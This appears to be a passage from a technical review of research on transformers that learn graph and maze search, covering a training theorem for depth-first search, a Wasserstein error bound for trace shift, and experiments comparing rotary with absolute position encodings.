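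The training theorem covers only the two-layer network, and only when training is limited to the parts of the second layer that decide where its heads attend. The training graphs all have the same shape, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead ends, but every possible labelling of their nodes appears equally often. From a suitable starting point, the loss falls towards zero for every valid search of every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In a simulation with 16 nodes, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states taken from 300 random graphs.

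The model can generalise this broadly from one shape of graph because the symmetry of the training data reduces its trainable matrices to eight numbers, which are too few to store a layout. These numbers mainly determine how strongly matching and non-matching nodes attract attention. A maze model, by contrast, has to learn millions of weights from random starting values, including those used to recognise adjacent cells.

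The theorem also does not cover graphs with more nodes, because every node has its own place in the network's input. Depth-first search is easier to continue than A*, because its next move is always to a neighbour of the current node or back to the previous one, whereas A* chooses among all the open cells. No comparable theorem shows that training finds A*'s rule for making that choice.

### Traces with a different shape

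Longer or more winding searches can produce traces unlike those in training, even if the rules stay the same. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, describe each trace by twelve numbers, including the depth of the search tree, the length of the search and the rate of backtracking. They then bound the change in a model's error rate between training and test:

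|test error − training error| ≤ K · W₁ + 2ε.

W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the training traces, as points in this twelve-dimensional space, would have to move to match the test traces. K is the most the error rate can change per unit of distance, and ε allows for whatever the twelve numbers don't capture.

The analysis predicts a much larger K for models that encode each token's absolute position. In these models, if the same piece of search occurs 64 tokens later, its attention scores change. With rotary encoding, which uses relative positions, the scores within that piece stay the same. Zhang and colleagues prove both results about the scores, but they assume that the changed scores send the search down a wrong branch and that rotary models otherwise respond smoothly. They also assume that a fixed number of layers can only handle a limited search depth,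 and from this they derive a minimum error rate for deeper search trees.

To test these predictions, they trained 54 transformers on Countdown, the number game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, using breadth-first traces, depth-first traces or an equal mixture of both. Averaged over the test sets, rotary encoding did better than absolute positions in 25 of 27 matched pairs. The largest wide models trained on the mixture solved 54 percent of problems with rotary encoding and 42 percent with absolute positions. Among medium and large models with absolute positions, deep networks always beat wide ones, but with rotary encoding the largest deep and wide networks differed by less than one percentage point.

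The comparison between test sets is less informative. The breadth-first, depth-first and mixed sets draw their problems from the same distribution, and a model is given only the problem before it writes its own search, so its error rate should not depend on which program wrote the reference trace. The experiment does not directly test whether error grows with W₁.

Shifting the position numbers tests the encodings more directly. A shift of 16 or 64 positions changed none of a rotary model's 94,278 next-step predictions, but it changed more than a quarter of the predictions of a model with absolute positions. The absolute model's success rate fell from 53 percent to about 13 percent. The rotary model's stability follows directly from its design, but the absolute model's drop does not, and the two models also differed in size and training data.

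For mazes, this helps explain why, among Spies and colleagues' models, only those with rotary encoding could solve any mazes with more connections than in training. But rotary encoding is not enough. Valmeekam and colleagues used the Qwen architecture, which has it, and their model still broke down on searches slightly longer than those in training. Moving a piece of trace to a later position doesn't change the distances within it, but a longer A* search can put a cell's "create" line further from its "close" line than in any training trace, with more open cells to compare in between.
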